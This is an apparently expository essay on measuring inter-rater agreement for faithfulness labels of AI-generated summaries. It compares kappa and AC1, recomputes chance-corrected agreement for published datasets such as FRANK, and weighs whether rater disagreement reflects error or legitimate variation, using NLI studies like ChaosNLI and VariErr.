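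Published results often include both kappa and AC1, and the two can be far apart. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, compares them on diagnoses of personality disorders. For one disorder, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88 to 100% of cases. Kappa ranged from 0.565 to 1.0 and AC1 from 0.757 to 1.0. The paper treats AC1's closeness to the percentage agreement as an advantage. That is a weak argument, since a correction is meant to measure something the percentage doesn't.

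*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collects social media comments about harms from AI, and two annotators checked samples from each stage of its pipeline. In some samples, one annotator marked every item the same way and kappa was 0.000. The paper relied on AC1 and raw agreement, which were high. Kappa is always zero in that case, however many items the other annotator rejects. If one annotator never rejects anything, the sample contains no evidence that both can recognise a bad item, and using AC1 instead of kappa doesn't change that.

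*AnyGroundBench* (2026), a video benchmark, reports only agreement and AC1, and interprets AC1 using verbal grades designed for kappa. Its quality checks on surgery videos had 83% agreement and an AC1 of 0.782, near the top of the "substantial" grade. If each check was a choice between accept and reject, these figures imply that 2*p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.22 and Fleiss' kappa is roughly 0.2.

Kappa is more useful than AC1 for faithfulness labels, because raters are usually there to find the errors. If the 20 hard sentences in the second batch are the unfaithful ones, each rater catches only half of the errors and a quarter are missed by both, yet AC1 is still 0.88. If the hard sentences are instead a random mixture of faithful and unfaithful ones, and the errors are easy to spot, kappa understates the raters' reliability. Nobody can tell which case applies from the four cells alone.

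The best protection is to publish the cells, or at least agreement on each label separately. In the second batch, agreement is 170/180 (94%) for "faithful" and 10/20 (50%) for "unfaithful". Menzner and Leidner add that researchers should choose their main coefficient before they see the results. Otherwise they may be tempted to pick the one that makes the data look best.

### What five independent raters would score

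The prevalence problem also affects the majority fractions that Durmus and colleagues report, which are not corrected for chance. Their published rates are enough to calculate the correction.

Suppose five raters each say "faithful" with probability $p$, independently of one another and of the sentence. Write $s=p(1-p)$. There are three possible splits:

| Split | Probability | Majority fraction |
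|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | $1-5s+5s^2$ | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | $5s(1-3s)$ | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | $10s^2$ | 0.6 |

Multiplying each probability by its majority fraction and adding up gives

$$(1-5s+5s^2)+(4s-12s^2)+6s^2=1-s-s^2$$

This is the figure expected if raters' votes did not depend on the sentence they were judging. If some sentences attract more "faithful" votes than others, the expected figure is higher, because $1-s-s^2$ is a convex function of $p$.

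| Trained on | Summarizer | Expected by chance | Observed | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | PGC | 74.6% | 77.3% | 0.19 |
| CNN/DailyMail | FastRL | 73.6% | 77.5% | 0.22 |
| CNN/DailyMail | BottomUp | 71.7% | 76.0% | 0.22 |
| CNN/DailyMail | BertSum | 95.1% | 95.1% | 0.23 |
| XSum | PGC | 70.1% | 71.6% | 0.12 |
| XSum | TConv | 70.6% | 69.9% | 0.05 |
| XSum | BertSum | 70.4% | 70.0% | 0.06 |

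The expected figures and the kappas are calculated here from the published rates, and Durmus and colleagues report neither. Both assume five raters per sentence, but the paper gives that number only for the earlier step, when workers judged whether sentences made sense. Three raters would fit poorly because the chance formula for three, $1-s$, gives about 76% for the XSum summarizers, well above what they scored.

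The samples were also small, at 200 sentences per summarizer, so chance alone could move most of these figures by about two points in either direction. All three XSum results are within that range, so the raters agreed on XSum sentences about as often as they would have if they had voted independently.

The last column gives the highest Fleiss' kappa the raters could have reached, without assuming a model of how they vote. For a given majority fraction $M$ from five raters, pairwise agreement is highest when the votes on every sentence are either unanimous or split 3–2, and it then equals $1.5M-0.5$. Putting that into the formula for kappa gives the maximum, which is very low on XSum and not high on CNN/DailyMail either. BertSum's 95% agreement reflects how rarely raters rejected anything, and their AC1 would be about 0.90 even if they had voted without reading.

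For three of the CNN/DailyMail summarizers, agreement is about three to four points above chance, more than sampling error would easily explain. This is some evidence that raters did better on the less abstractive dataset. But the main finding is that they did badly on both datasets once the copied and meaningless sentences were removed.

Workers who disagreed may each have had a sensible reason for their vote, such as a strict view of what counts as support. The averages still carry some information, since BertSum's XSum sentences received clearly more "faithful" votes than those of the other two summarizers. But the label on any single XSum sentence is close to random when it comes from a majority of five votes like these.

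### FRANK in full

FRANK, the largest of the early datasets, shows that a better-controlled task can raise agreement. Pagnoni and colleagues first tried asking raters to score each summary as a whole, but agreement was higher when three raters judged every sentence separately, with the rest of the summary visible. Each rater first decided whether the article supported the sentence. If it didn't, the rater chose one or more types of error from a list, which included "other" for anything that didn't fit.

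The examples below go with a short source text. It says that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, that scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA before they could run trials, and that trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine |
| Wrong participant or attribute | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
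| Wrong circumstance | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 |
| Faulty reference | "They say ...", when the summary has mentioned nobody who could be "they" |
| Faulty link | Scientists run the trials first and then sequence the DNA |
| Not in the article | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Meaningless grammar | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" |

FRANK reports a majority fraction of 91% and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58 for the same yes-or-no votes. The two figures are compatible, even though they seem to indicate very different levels of agreement.

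With three raters and two labels, every sentence is either unanimous or split 2–1. If $u$ is the unanimous share, then the majority fraction is $M=u+\tfrac{2}{3}(1-u)$, so $u=3M-2$. A majority fraction of 91% means the raters were unanimous on 73% of sentences and split on 27%. A 2–1 split contains one agreeing pair out of three, so pairwise agreement is 0.73 + 0.27/3 = 82%.

A kappa of 0.58 implies chance agreement of about 57%, since (0.82 − 0.57)/(1 − 0.57) is 0.58. That means about 31% of all votes reported an error. The published error rates fit this. If 92% of the 1,000 one-sentence XSum summaries contained an error, and 43% of the 1,250 CNN/DailyMail summaries contained at least one, then at least 29% of the sentences were faulty.

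The same conversion shows that Koh and colleagues' two agreement figures for long documents, which looked directly comparable with FRANK's, can't both describe a yes-or-no decision. A majority fraction of 84% from three raters would mean pairwise agreement of 68%. Chance agreement with two labels is at least 50%, so kappa could be no higher than 0.36, yet the published value is 0.52. The figures may also cover the choice of error type, but then we would be comparing two different tasks when we measure the small fall from FRANK's 0.58.

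Pagnoni and colleagues compare their 91% agreement with an average of 76.7% for Durmus and colleagues. The two studies used different sentences and screened raters differently, and the agreement expected by chance also differs. Raters who voted at random at FRANK's rates would score 79% in groups of three and 74% in groups of five. FRANK's raters probably did agree better, but the evidence for that is their kappa of 0.58, compared with kappas of at most 0.23 for Durmus and colleagues.

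Raters agreed less on the type of error than on whether a sentence had one. On the sentences that all three raters rejected, kappa for the type of error was 0.39, with a majority fraction of 74%. They often confused a wrong relation or circumstance with information that isn't in the article. For example, if the article says that the FDA approved a vaccine and the summary says that the FDA rejected one, a rater could label the error as either a wrong relation or information that isn't in the article.

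Pagnoni and colleagues also compared the majority label with an expert's label on 201 sentences and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. They contrast this with earlier work by Falke and colleagues, which found a kappa of 0.65 with three crowd workers and at most 0.74 even with more than nine.

This kappa is unsurprisingly much higher than 0.58, because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes. Pairwise agreement would be 82% if each of three raters independently made a mistake on 10% of sentences, and their majority would then be wrong on only 2.8%. At FRANK's error rate, a kappa of 0.86 means that the majority and the expert differed on about 6% of sentences, or about 12 of 201. That is roughly twice what independent mistakes would produce, although 12 sentences are too few to support a firm conclusion. The extra disagreements could be the expert's own mistakes, or cases in which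 two raters made the same mistake.

### How precise a kappa is

Every coefficient is calculated from a sample of items, and a 95% confidence interval shows how much it might have varied with a different sample. For the first batch of 100 sentences, which has a kappa of 0.80, the standard large-sample formula gives an interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.92. The second batch has the same 90% agreement but a kappa of 0.44, with an interval of about 0.15 to 0.75. This interval is wider because one label is rare in the second batch, so kappa depends on a handful of items.

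Researchers generally use the bootstrap to estimate a confidence interval for alpha. They draw many new samples from their items, each as large as the original and with repeats allowed. They recalculate alpha for each sample and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. If several sentences come from the same article, it's safer to draw whole articles, since a confusing article can cause disagreement about all its sentences.

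*Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) illustrates how little a small sample can establish. Three people judged whether newspaper articles were about uncertainty over economic policy, and each pair judged 40 of the same articles.

| Raters | Articles | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | 95% interval | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 40 | 75.0% | 0.47 | 0.16–0.73 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 3 | 40 | 92.5% | 0.83 | 0.62–1.00 | 0.86 |
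| 2 and 3 | 40 | 95.0% | 0.90 | 0.74–1.00 | 0.90 |
| All pairs | 120 | 87.5% | 0.74 | 0.60–0.85 | 0.76 |

The first pair's true kappa could be anywhere from very poor to fairly good. Even with all 120 articles, the interval is 0.25 wide. The labels divide fairly evenly, with 61% in one class, and AC1 is close to kappa throughout, so the choice between AC1 and kappa matters much less than the sample size.

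Some papers instead report a significance test, usually of whether agreement is better than chance. Artstein and Poesio consider that uninteresting. Raters who read the text at all should beat chance, and a large enough sample will make a kappa of 0.05 statistically significant. Users of the labels need to know how far the raters are from perfect agreement.

### Where the cut-offs come from

The best-known scale for interpreting kappa comes from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch. It calls values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted the divisions were arbitrary, though they thought them useful. According to *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a systematic review, they offered the scale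 as a benchmark for the example in their own paper, but most of the imaging studies that report kappa use it.

Language researchers tend to follow Klaus Krippendorff, who treated values above 0.8 as good and those between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff's original wording about 0.67 was very cautious, and that he later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". They call choosing an adequate level "little more than a black art". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) nonetheless teaches that values above 0.6 are generally considered acceptable and values above 0.8 strong.

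In medicine, McHugh proposed a stricter scale, on which a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 is weak and 0.60 to 0.79 only moderate. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* summarises the reasoning: 61% agreement shouldn't count as substantial if it leaves an error rate of about 40%. This confuses kappa with percentage agreement. When labels divide evenly, a kappa of 0.61 means about 80% agreement, which two raters would reach if each independently mislabelled about 11% of items. The argument therefore doesn't support the stricter scale, though that scale may still be right for a clinical laboratory.

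FRANK's 0.58 is therefore moderate, weak, just short of acceptable, or too low even for tentative conclusions, depending on the scale. None of these grades depends on how the labels will be used. Someone comparing the average error rates of two summarizers can tolerate a lot of random disagreement about single sentences, but someone using each label to mark an automatic judge right or wrong can't. James cites a proposal by Wong and colleagues to drop universal thresholds and compare a result with what other raters achieve when they repeat the same task. That seems a better way to interpret 0.58 than any of the scales, though it costs more.

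If raters discuss the difficult items before agreement is calculated, the coefficient also partly measures their ability to compromise. Artstein and Poesio also object to using close collaborators as raters, since they may agree because they know what the researcher wants, while strangers with the same instructions might not. The figure to look for is agreement before the raters resolve their differences, which the Polish study and *Move Fast and Mend Things* both calculated.

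### Asking the same rater twice

All these coefficients can also measure agreement between one person's ratings on two occasions. For example, *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* had specialists read scans of hip and knee implants twice and compared the readings using both kappa and AC1. Repeat judgements are rarer for text, but Tang and colleagues had crowd workers score summaries again after a week.

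The repeat rate helps separate raters' own inconsistency from stable differences between them. Suppose raters change their answers on 20% of sentences when they see them again. If everyone had the same tendencies on each sentence, two different raters would also disagree on 20%. If they disagree on 35%, the extra 15 points come from stable differences, such as a stricter idea of what counts as support. In the earlier example of the flood that "may have damaged the wiring", two perfectly consistent raters might always disagree because one accepts the sentence every time and the other rejects it every time.

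A high repeat rate can be misleading if raters remember their first answers, so the second round should come after a delay, with the items in a different order. A high rate also doesn't show that a rater is right, because someone who misreads "may have" as "has" will probably do it again.

### Reliable labels that are wrong

Artstein and Poesio compare raters to two witnesses of the same event, who can agree completely and both be mistaken because they share a prejudice. A bad rule can have the same effect. If raters had to accept any sentence whose names and numbers all appear in the source, they would agree almost perfectly, but they would all accept a claim that the flood *ruined* about 4,000 books when it had only flooded the basement that held them. James adds that tight deadlines can raise agreement by pushing raters towards superficial judgements.

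Errors in human labels can also make automatic systems look better than they are. Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, studied ratings of classroom teaching, a task on which even experts agreed poorly. Some of the models tested were better than human raters by standard measures. Methods that accounted for label errors revealed spurious correlations and racial biases in both the models' ratings and the human ones.

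FRANK has a clear example of a mistake that raters share. A summary sentence may begin with "she" when the summary hasn't mentioned any woman. The instructions explicitly described this as an error, but raters have just read the article and know who "she" is, so they overlook it. Pagnoni and colleagues looked at sentences on which two raters reported a faulty reference and the third disagreed. In 70% of these cases the third rater had seen no error at all, a much higher share than for other error types.

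Those are the cases in which two people caught the problem. If each rater independently missed 60% of such errors (an invented figure), all three would miss 22% of them and at least two would miss 65%. The reference label for that 65% would be "faithful", and a third of those wrong labels would be unanimous, so they would count as agreement in the kappa calculation.

Planted errors can expose a blind spot like this only if they include the kind of error that raters overlook. During the task, Pagnoni and colleagues inserted sentences with a reversed meaning, a swapped pronoun, scrambled words or content from another article. None of these is a correct pronoun with no antecedent, so a rater could catch every planted error and still miss real errors of that kind.

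## Deciding whether disagreement is error or information

If all the raters overlook a faulty pronoun, they can agree unanimously on the wrong label. They may also disagree when none of them has made a mistake. Whether a developer should treat a 3–2 vote as a noisy label or as a sign that the item has no single label depends on how often such disagreement occurs.

On what we can call the error position, every item has a true label and votes are noisy readings of it. On the information position, some items support several defensible labels, and the spread of votes is itself the finding. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write both as measurement models. In the version with one truth, the answer that rater $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ depends on

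$$\mu_j+\beta_j+\rho_i+\sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the item's true label, $\beta_j$ is its difficulty, $\rho_i$ is a lasting tendency of the rater, such as strictness, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a momentary slip. The sum represents a leaning toward an answer, and a further formula converts it into the probability of that answer. To allow an item more than one true label, Chew and colleagues replace $\mu_j$ with $\mu_j+\delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is the rater's stable reading of that item.

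The dispute is about how large $\delta_{ij}$ gets. We can't tell from most datasets, because each rater judges each item once, and a slip and a stable reading can produce the same vote. The difficulty term also allows defenders of the error position to explain disagreement without assuming that raters are careless, since an item could be so hard that 40% of careful people get it wrong.

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) make the strongest case for treating disagreement as information. They hold that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and is most closely related to agreement and consensus. Their "crowd truth" method uses the spread of a crowd's labels to represent the range of reasonable interpretations. This view is a problem for checking outputs against a source, because if truth comes down to agreement, a sentence with a faulty pronoun is correct when all three raters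 miss the error. A follow-up, *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), relies only on the weaker claim that disagreement doesn't always come from poor work and can indicate that an item is ambiguous.

Disagreement that remains when no rater has made a mistake is usually called human label variation, a term from Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views can't all hold. She distinguishes it from mistakes such as slips of attention, but considers telling the two apart an open problem. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) go further in their review of research on data labelling from 2020 to 2025, describing the whole idea of ground truth as resting on a "positivistic fallacy". Even if they are right, someone with a 3–2 vote still has to work out whether the two dissenters misread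 the source.

### Entailment as a stand-in for faithfulness

Most of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI). A rater reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). If the premise is a source document and the hypothesis is a summary sentence, this is very nearly a faithfulness check.

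The two tasks also share an unsettled rule for what counts as entailment. In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is true. The people who built the early NLI datasets used a looser test, which asks whether a typical reader with common background knowledge would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) recounts that some researchers then wanted precise limits on how much world knowledge may count, while others wanted a task that felt natural to untrained people. Later datasets mostly followed the second approach. The example of the flood that "may have damaged the wiring" fails the logical test but probably passes the looser one.

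Faithfulness rating usually has fewer labels than NLI. Raters mark both contradictions and neutral statements as "unsupported", so any disagreement between those two labels disappears. In one NLI item, the premise describes traditional boats "guided by their experienced pilots", and the hypothesis says there is a lack of experienced pilots for them. Of 100 raters, 7 chose entailment, 45 neutral and 48 contradiction. NLI raters were almost evenly split, but 93 of the 100 would call the sentence unsupported. Choi (2026) lists the votes for eight such items in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*. On average, the most common label has 61% of the votes, and merging neutral with contradiction raises this to 87%. Eight examples are too few to estimate the general size of the effect, but they show that NLI results can overstate how often people would disagree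 about faithfulness.

NLI can also understate it. The premises are usually a sentence or two long, so raters have almost nothing to search, whereas Ding and colleagues' raters spent the longest on finding the evidence.

### Splits that a hundred votes do not remove

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked whether disagreements in NLI would reappear with different raters. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed every pair to 50 crowd workers, who rated how likely the hypothesis was on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. After removing unreliable workers and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled each worker's ratings, since some people use the ends of a slider more than others.

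For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which they would expect if there were one true answer with errors scattered around it. The other could use several bell curves. If a second peak had been an accident of who took part, the model with several curves should have predicted the held-out ratings worse than the single curve did, but this rarely happened. Most pairs had only one peak, but about 20% had a second peak with more than a fifth of the total weight.

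In one of the pairs with two-peaked ratings, raters disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. In another, they disagreed about whether something must be true if a person "confesses that" it is. A summary that turned "he confessed that he took the money" into "he took the money" would presumably divide faithfulness raters too.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected far more votes. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. About two thirds are NLI items from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, chosen because only three of the original five raters had agreed on them. The rest come from a related task, choosing which of two events better explains a story's ending.

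Nie and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement, so they couldn't use agreement to screen out careless workers. Instead, they screened with questions on which more than 95% of 50 earlier workers had agreed. New workers had to answer five of these correctly and then pass a training round. After that, one question in ten was a hidden check, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy fell below 75%.

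A minority can persist as raters are added even if every dissenting vote is a mistake. If people slip 8% of the time, about 8 in 100 will be wrong, and so will about 80 in 1,000. More votes only make the estimate of the split more precise. For an evenly divided item, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five votes and 5 points with a hundred. To tell whether a minority reflects more than mistakes, we need to compare its size with the rate of slips on items that nobody disputes. In ChaosNLI, workers' accuracy on check questions levelled off at around 92%, which puts that rate at about 8%.

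Two items that both started with a 3–2 vote for entailment come out very differently:

| Premise | Hypothesis | 100 new votes |
|---|---|---|
| A woman sits on a bench wearing headphones | She is listening to music | 93 neutral, 7 entailment |
| A person glides with a huge parachute attached | The person is falling to safety with the parachute | 50 neutral, 50 entailment |

Seven dissenters in a hundred is about what slips alone would produce, so the headphones item fits the error position: the original majority was wrong. The parachute item doesn't fit, unless half of a screened workforce found it too hard. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, illustrate legitimate variation with an item that falls between these two. Its premise is that technological advances generally come in waves, and its hypothesis is that advances in electronics do. The vote was 82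 entailment, 17 neutral and 1 contradiction. Eighteen dissenters are more than the usual rate of slips would explain, but a somewhat trickier question might produce more slips.

The larger vote overturned the original majority on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI ones. These may be the study's most useful results for people who label with five raters, because they show that a 3–2 majority often doesn't match what most people would say. Collecting more votes can therefore resolve some of these splits. The selection of items inflates the rates, though, and the changed labels make up only 4% and 5% of the complete development sets.

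### When raters see more of the evidence

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when given more context. They were testing whether raters disagree because a short premise leaves gaps that each person fills differently. They showed people single words, then sentences containing those words, and then a full paragraph with a sentence to judge against it. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs.

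More reading also gives raters more chances to lose concentration, which would spread the ratings out without creating distinct groups. A model with several peaks predicted the held-out ratings better than a model with one, and its advantage rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences but barely changed for paragraphs, at 0.22. So the extra disagreement over paragraphs looks more like noise than new readings. Sources in faithfulness checks are often much longer than a paragraph, so the noise could well be worse there.

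*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether disagreement changes with the kind of evidence raters see. SNLI's premises are captions of photographs, so the same five raters could judge 225 hypotheses first against the caption and later against the photograph itself. A photograph shows many details that a caption omits, but disagreement fell on only 63 items and rose on 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero.

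Riedler and colleagues report that the pattern of disagreement changed on 75.6% of items, but one changed vote out of five is enough to count. The raters also never judged the same version twice, so we don't know how many votes would have changed anyway. The raters' confidence ratings are more informative. When judging captions, raters averaged 5.4 out of 6 on unanimous items and still 4.7 on items that split 3–2. People who are guessing wouldn't usually report that much confidence, though people who have misread something might.

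### Letting raters take a label back

The best evidence for the error position comes from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024). Four raters with training in linguistics labelled 500 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI. They could give an item more than one label and had to write a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four raters judged whether each of the 1,933 reasons, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who wrote it. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it rejected their own reason for it.

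Some errors are obvious once the rater's reason is visible. In one item, the premise is that the Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert people, and the hypothesis is that their presence helped to convert them. All four raters chose contradiction, but one also chose entailment, giving the reason "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence has a speaker, so this reason was probably meant for another item. All four raters rejected the reason, including the one who wrote it. Without the written reasons, the entailment label would have looked like a minority reading.

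Other cases are less clear. In one item, the premise is that the price of a newspaper insert "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis is that inserts can cost as much as $5. One rater chose contradiction because the text gives cents rather than dollars, but later withdrew the label, presumably after seeing two colleagues point out that the text gives only the lowest price. The label is an error by the study's definition, even though two of the other three raters accepted the reason for it.

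Raters withdrew 221 of their 1,933 reasons (11%), and 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) turned out to be errors. The paper also describes 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) as containing errors. That count must use a different definition, since 129 labels can't be spread over 188 items. It presumably includes every item on which a rater withdrew a reason, even if another rater still stood by the label.

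That leaves 749 labels for 500 items. No item can have more than three, so at least 125 items (25%) kept two or more labels that somebody still defended. Counting only labels with a reason that at least two of the other three raters accepted, 642 remain, and at least 71 items (14%) still have more than one. These are minimums, but the items were chosen because people had disagreed about them, so far fewer items in ordinary text should have more than one defensible label.

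Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 before the second round to 0.50 after raters withdrew some of their labels, and to 0.69 when only labels approved by peers remained. The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because deleting labels that other raters reject will raise agreement even if nobody has changed their mind.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also checked whether unpopular labels are usually mistakes, which is the assumption behind majority voting. They ranked the 878 labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 workers had chosen each one. Of the 100 least popular, 35 were errors, compared with 15% of all labels. Unpopular labels were therefore more likely to be errors, but for each of the other 65, at least one annotator reread their reason for the label a month or more later and still thought it made sense.

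However, raters can stand by a label that is wrong. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes NLI items on which raters disagreed although typically only one label was correct. The items involve sentences that leave out an action. For example, "She began the book" suggests that she began to read it, but she could be writing it. According to the paper, raters disagreed because some of them had trouble imagining a different scenario. Asking those raters again, or asking more people like them, would produce the same split unless someone pointed out the other scenario.

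### Predicting who will disagree, and about what

If raters disagree because of the item itself, its wording might predict the disagreement. Choi tested words such as "not", "every", "most" and "only", which change the inferences a sentence allows. For example, "some dogs bark" implies that some animals bark, but "no dogs bark" doesn't imply that no animals do. Raters who lose track of such words should disagree with raters who don't.

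These words explained less than 4% of the variation in how divided raters were across 3,113 ChaosNLI items, and a larger set of 20 grammatical features explained 5%. Given one item from the more divided half and one from the less divided half, a model using those features would identify the more divided one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hypotheses with these words also didn't have a detectably larger share of VariErr's errors. All the items had low agreement, which makes differences harder to find, but logical slips are probably not the main reason people disagree about them. Choi suggests looking at world knowledge and at how people infer what a text leaves unstated.

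In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise which of four raters had written the labels and reasons in VariErr. It was right 57% of the time from a single label and reason, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 by the same rater. So the raters have stable habits. Some are habits of judgement, since one rater chose "neutral" more often than the others and another chose "contradiction" more often. But many are habits of writing. Features such as sentence length and the use of words like "might" were enough to identify the rater 50% of the time, and recognising a rater's writing style does not show whether they read the premise differently.

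Chew and colleagues tried to measure the stable readings directly. Using VariErr's second round, they estimated how much the chance of accepting a reason varies with four things:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Who is judging the reason | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pairing of judge and author | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the reason | 0.02 |

They conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single truth, but the numbers don't support this very well. By their own criterion, the variances for authors and pairings should be much larger than the variance for items, and they are much smaller. The judge is the largest source of variance, but a judge who is strict with everybody also fits the single-truth model, as $\rho_i$. Only the pairings come close to measuring shared readings, and in 4 of the 16 pairings people are judging their own reasons, which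 they may favour. Chew and colleagues also caution that two raters can reliably agree because they share a bad shortcut.

### Four tests and what each can rule out

These studies suggest four things to check when raters disagree. The table shows what to expect if the disagreement comes from random slips, a mistake many raters share, or a real difference in reading.

| Test | Random slips | Shared mistake | Several defensible readings |
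|---|---|---|---|
| Add raters | Minority stays near the usual rate of slips | Split stays large | Split stays large |
| Ask the same raters again | Different people dissent | Mostly the same people dissent | Mostly the same people dissent |
| Show each side the other's reason | Dissenters withdraw | One side withdraws | Both sides stay |
| Predict votes from the text or the rater | Little success | Some success | Some success |

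Three of the four tests can't distinguish a shared mistake from a real difference in reading. They are still worth running because they can rule out random slips, the easiest kind of disagreement to fix. But finding that a split is large, stable and predictable shows only that it is systematic, and arguments for treating disagreement as information often rest on that evidence alone.

Asking the same raters to label a sentence again can show whether a 60–40 split reflects random answers or firm disagreement. If the sentence is so hard that every rater in effect answers at random, with a 60% chance of accepting it, a rater's second answer will match the first only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If 60% of raters firmly accept it and 40% firmly reject it, nearly all the second answers will match. VariErr comes close to this test, but its raters judged their earlier reasons instead of labelling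 the items again.

Showing raters each other's reasons is the only test that can expose a mistake several of them share, though it can't catch one that every rater makes, because nobody will write the objection. Raters may also give way to a confident colleague or defend a bad answer out of pride. VariErr reduced both risks by hiding names and waiting at least a month. In its second round, raters tended to stand by "neutral" in particular. Either the rater who wrote the reason or the peers rejected 153 reasons for that label, and the writers still accepted 92 of them. "Neutral" means that the premise doesn't settle the statement, so faithfulness raters would have the same kind of dispute over whether an inference goes too far.

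### From matters of taste to support by a source

The case for treating disagreement as information is strongest where the label records a reaction. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed a collection of 58,011 Reddit comments in which three to five raters chose among 27 emotions and "neutral". The raters agreed unanimously on only 13.6% of comments. If one person reads a sarcastic comment as amused and another reads it as annoyed, there may be no evidence that would show either is wrong.

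Xu and colleagues focus mainly on a similar kind of label, preference data, in which people choose the better of two AI answers. They argue that researchers first treated variation in labels as noise and then as a useful signal, and should now preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it reflects the diversity of human values. When a user asks for five blue cocktails, for example, one rater prefers the answer that starts with a Blue Hawaiian, and another prefers the one with a friendly introduction. They cite research on two preference datasets in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were due to pure error.

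This argument mostly doesn't apply to faithfulness. For example, raters could still be split 60–40 after a hundred votes and a second round over the claim that the flood in the library passage *ruined* about 4,000 books. But anyone who rereads the passage can see that it contains nothing about what happened to the books. The raters who accepted the claim weren't expressing a value that a dataset should represent.

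The claim that the flood may have damaged the wiring could produce the same 60–40 vote, but here there is a good case for treating the disagreement as information. Raters on both sides can understand the other's reason and still keep their label, because they were never told how strong an inference had to be. A majority vote would hide this gap in the instructions.

Unlike a difference in taste, this disagreement has an obvious remedy. A developer can decide that a claim counts as supported only if the source rules out every other explanation, or that it counts if a sensible reader would infer it. Someone summarising medical records might want the strict rule, while the looser one may be fine for local news. Once raters have the rule, a vote that breaks it is an error, even if the same vote was defensible before. The original disagreement was still informative because it revealed a gap in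 the instructions.

Raters who accept the same standard of inference can still disagree over whether "confess" implies guilt, and instructions can't list every such verb. Xu and colleagues mention that a court has to issue one ruling even when its judges disagree, but it also publishes the dissents. For such cases, a faithfulness dataset could likewise give one reference label and keep the individual votes and reasons beside it, whatever a developer later decides to train on.

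Collecting reasons is practical, at least for short texts. Each VariErr rater spent about 26 hours labelling and explaining 500 items and about 15 hours on the second round. A team checking summaries could skip most of the second round by reviewing only the sentences that raters disagreed on, but it would miss mistakes that all the raters made.

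## Sorting disagreements by their cause

Once raters have written down their reasons, a team can sort the split votes by cause. Five causes cover most of the disagreements between people checking an output against a source, and they need different responses. The examples below all refer to the passage about the flooded library.

| Cause | Example of a disputed sentence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | "The flood ruined about 4,000 books." Some raters missed that the passage only says where the books were. | Correct the vote |
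| A missing rule | "The flood may have damaged the wiring." Nobody told the raters how strong an inference has to be. | Write a clearer guideline |
| An ambiguous sentence | "Engineers repaired the pipe that flooded the basement within a week." The last three words could describe the repair or the flooding. | Use a separate category |
| Unequal knowledge | "A steel magnate paid for the building." Only some raters know who Carnegie was. | Find a better-informed rater |
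| Different standards | "Engineers have repaired the pipe that closed the library." This is true, but readers may think the library has reopened. | Keep separate labels |

It's best to check for slips first, because they are quick to fix and can look like any of the other causes. The team shows each side the other's reason, as in the second round of VariErr, and corrects the vote if one side withdraws.

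If neither side changes its answer, they may have been answering different questions, as in the wiring example. After writing the missing rule, the team should also apply it to similar sentences that got unanimous votes, since those raters may all have assumed the opposite.

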